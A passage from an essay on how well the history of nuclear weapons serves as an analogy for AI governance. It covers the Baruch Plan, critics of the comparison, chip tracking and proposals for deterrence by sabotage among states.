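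Ord also lists sixteen people who he thinks made a large difference, some perhaps changing the date of the bomb by a year or more. They include Lyman Briggs, who shelved the British report, and Mark Oliphant, who made sure Lawrence heard of it. Ord admits that the list favours people whose actions turned out to matter. He thinks the scientists who tried to steer events had "significant foresight" but did not obviously do good overall.

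Hatz also summarises a 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. The best known was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this a rare moment when powerful people seriously discussed giving up a national monopoly to avoid an arms race. The plan failed because of growing hostility between the powers, fears for national sovereignty, American domestic politics and excessive secrecy, which damaged deliberation and trust. They caution that this is a single case and that the surviving records may be biased. In another work Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance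 permanent, and that a country behind in AI would view a similar offer the same way.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Public figures have used the comparison to support very different policies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, while Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a body like the American regulator of nuclear power stations. Others have used the comparison to support a race to develop AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Since people can use the same history to argue for both restraint and a race, it cannot settle which policy is right.

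The most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear weapon has one function, whereas the same AI model may write software, tutor a child and help a criminal. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear framework raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Rules for medical AI or for AI in banking would be easier to write than a treaty, but they would not cover a danger that arises while a company is testing a model, before any hospital or bank has bought it.

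Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But the harm from a released model comes later, through what its users do with it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay saying there is "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a powerful and improvable tool to the public.

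Hatz's survey of the critics adds that private companies dominate AI, while governments controlled nuclear weapons early on, that software is hard to detect, and that countries agreed about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima but do not agree about the danger of AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to likening AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. It also warns that equating AI with nuclear weapons could repeat the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

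These are good objections to copying nuclear treaties, but most of them contrast AI with the weapons programmes of the 1940s and later, and apply much less to atomic science before 1939. Universities did most of that work and published the results openly. An inspector could easily have overlooked the tabletop apparatus that revealed fission. Soddy expected atomic energy to replace coal and thaw the poles, so he too imagined a general-purpose technology. Nobody had yet seen an atomic explosion, so there was no agreement about the danger. The years of the early warnings resemble the present more than the Cold War does, except that in the 1930s the public had no atomic energy to use or misuse.

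### Learning from the differences

Hatz's main finding, offered in reply to the critics, is that researchers often use the nuclear comparison in ways that do not require AI to be much like a bomb. The comparison gives them a vocabulary for rivalry between states, shows them which policies have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. Finding out why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI is also useful in itself.

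Comparing AI with nuclear technology can help people find weaknesses in plans to control AI. Inspectors can track uranium because a bomb needs kilograms of a radioactive metal that is hard to purify. Several of the works Hatz reviewed propose tracking advanced chips in the same way, since few companies can make them. But chips give off no radiation, and once somebody has released a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training. People who design a plan to track chips must therefore also protect the models.

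Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would sabotage the data centres of a state seeking dominance through AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is finished, so governments would need to know how far their rivals had got. In 1943, American physicists misjudged how far the German bomb project had got.

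This reply works well for treaties and institutions, but it gives little help in deciding whom to believe. The differences between chips and uranium don't show whether Hinton or LeCun is right. The reply would also justify comparing AI with aircraft or the printing press, which differ from AI in instructive ways too. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the more urgent work, and that the regulation of aviation or medicines may be a better guide to it than arms control.

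Ord advises against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb. He suggests also studying the space race, radar, wartime code-breaking, the sequencing of the human genome, and technologies that advanced more gradually, such as semiconductors. Those histories could show how other teams handled rivals and secrets. To learn how far to trust experts who dismiss a danger, researchers would also have to collect warnings about dangers that never materialized.
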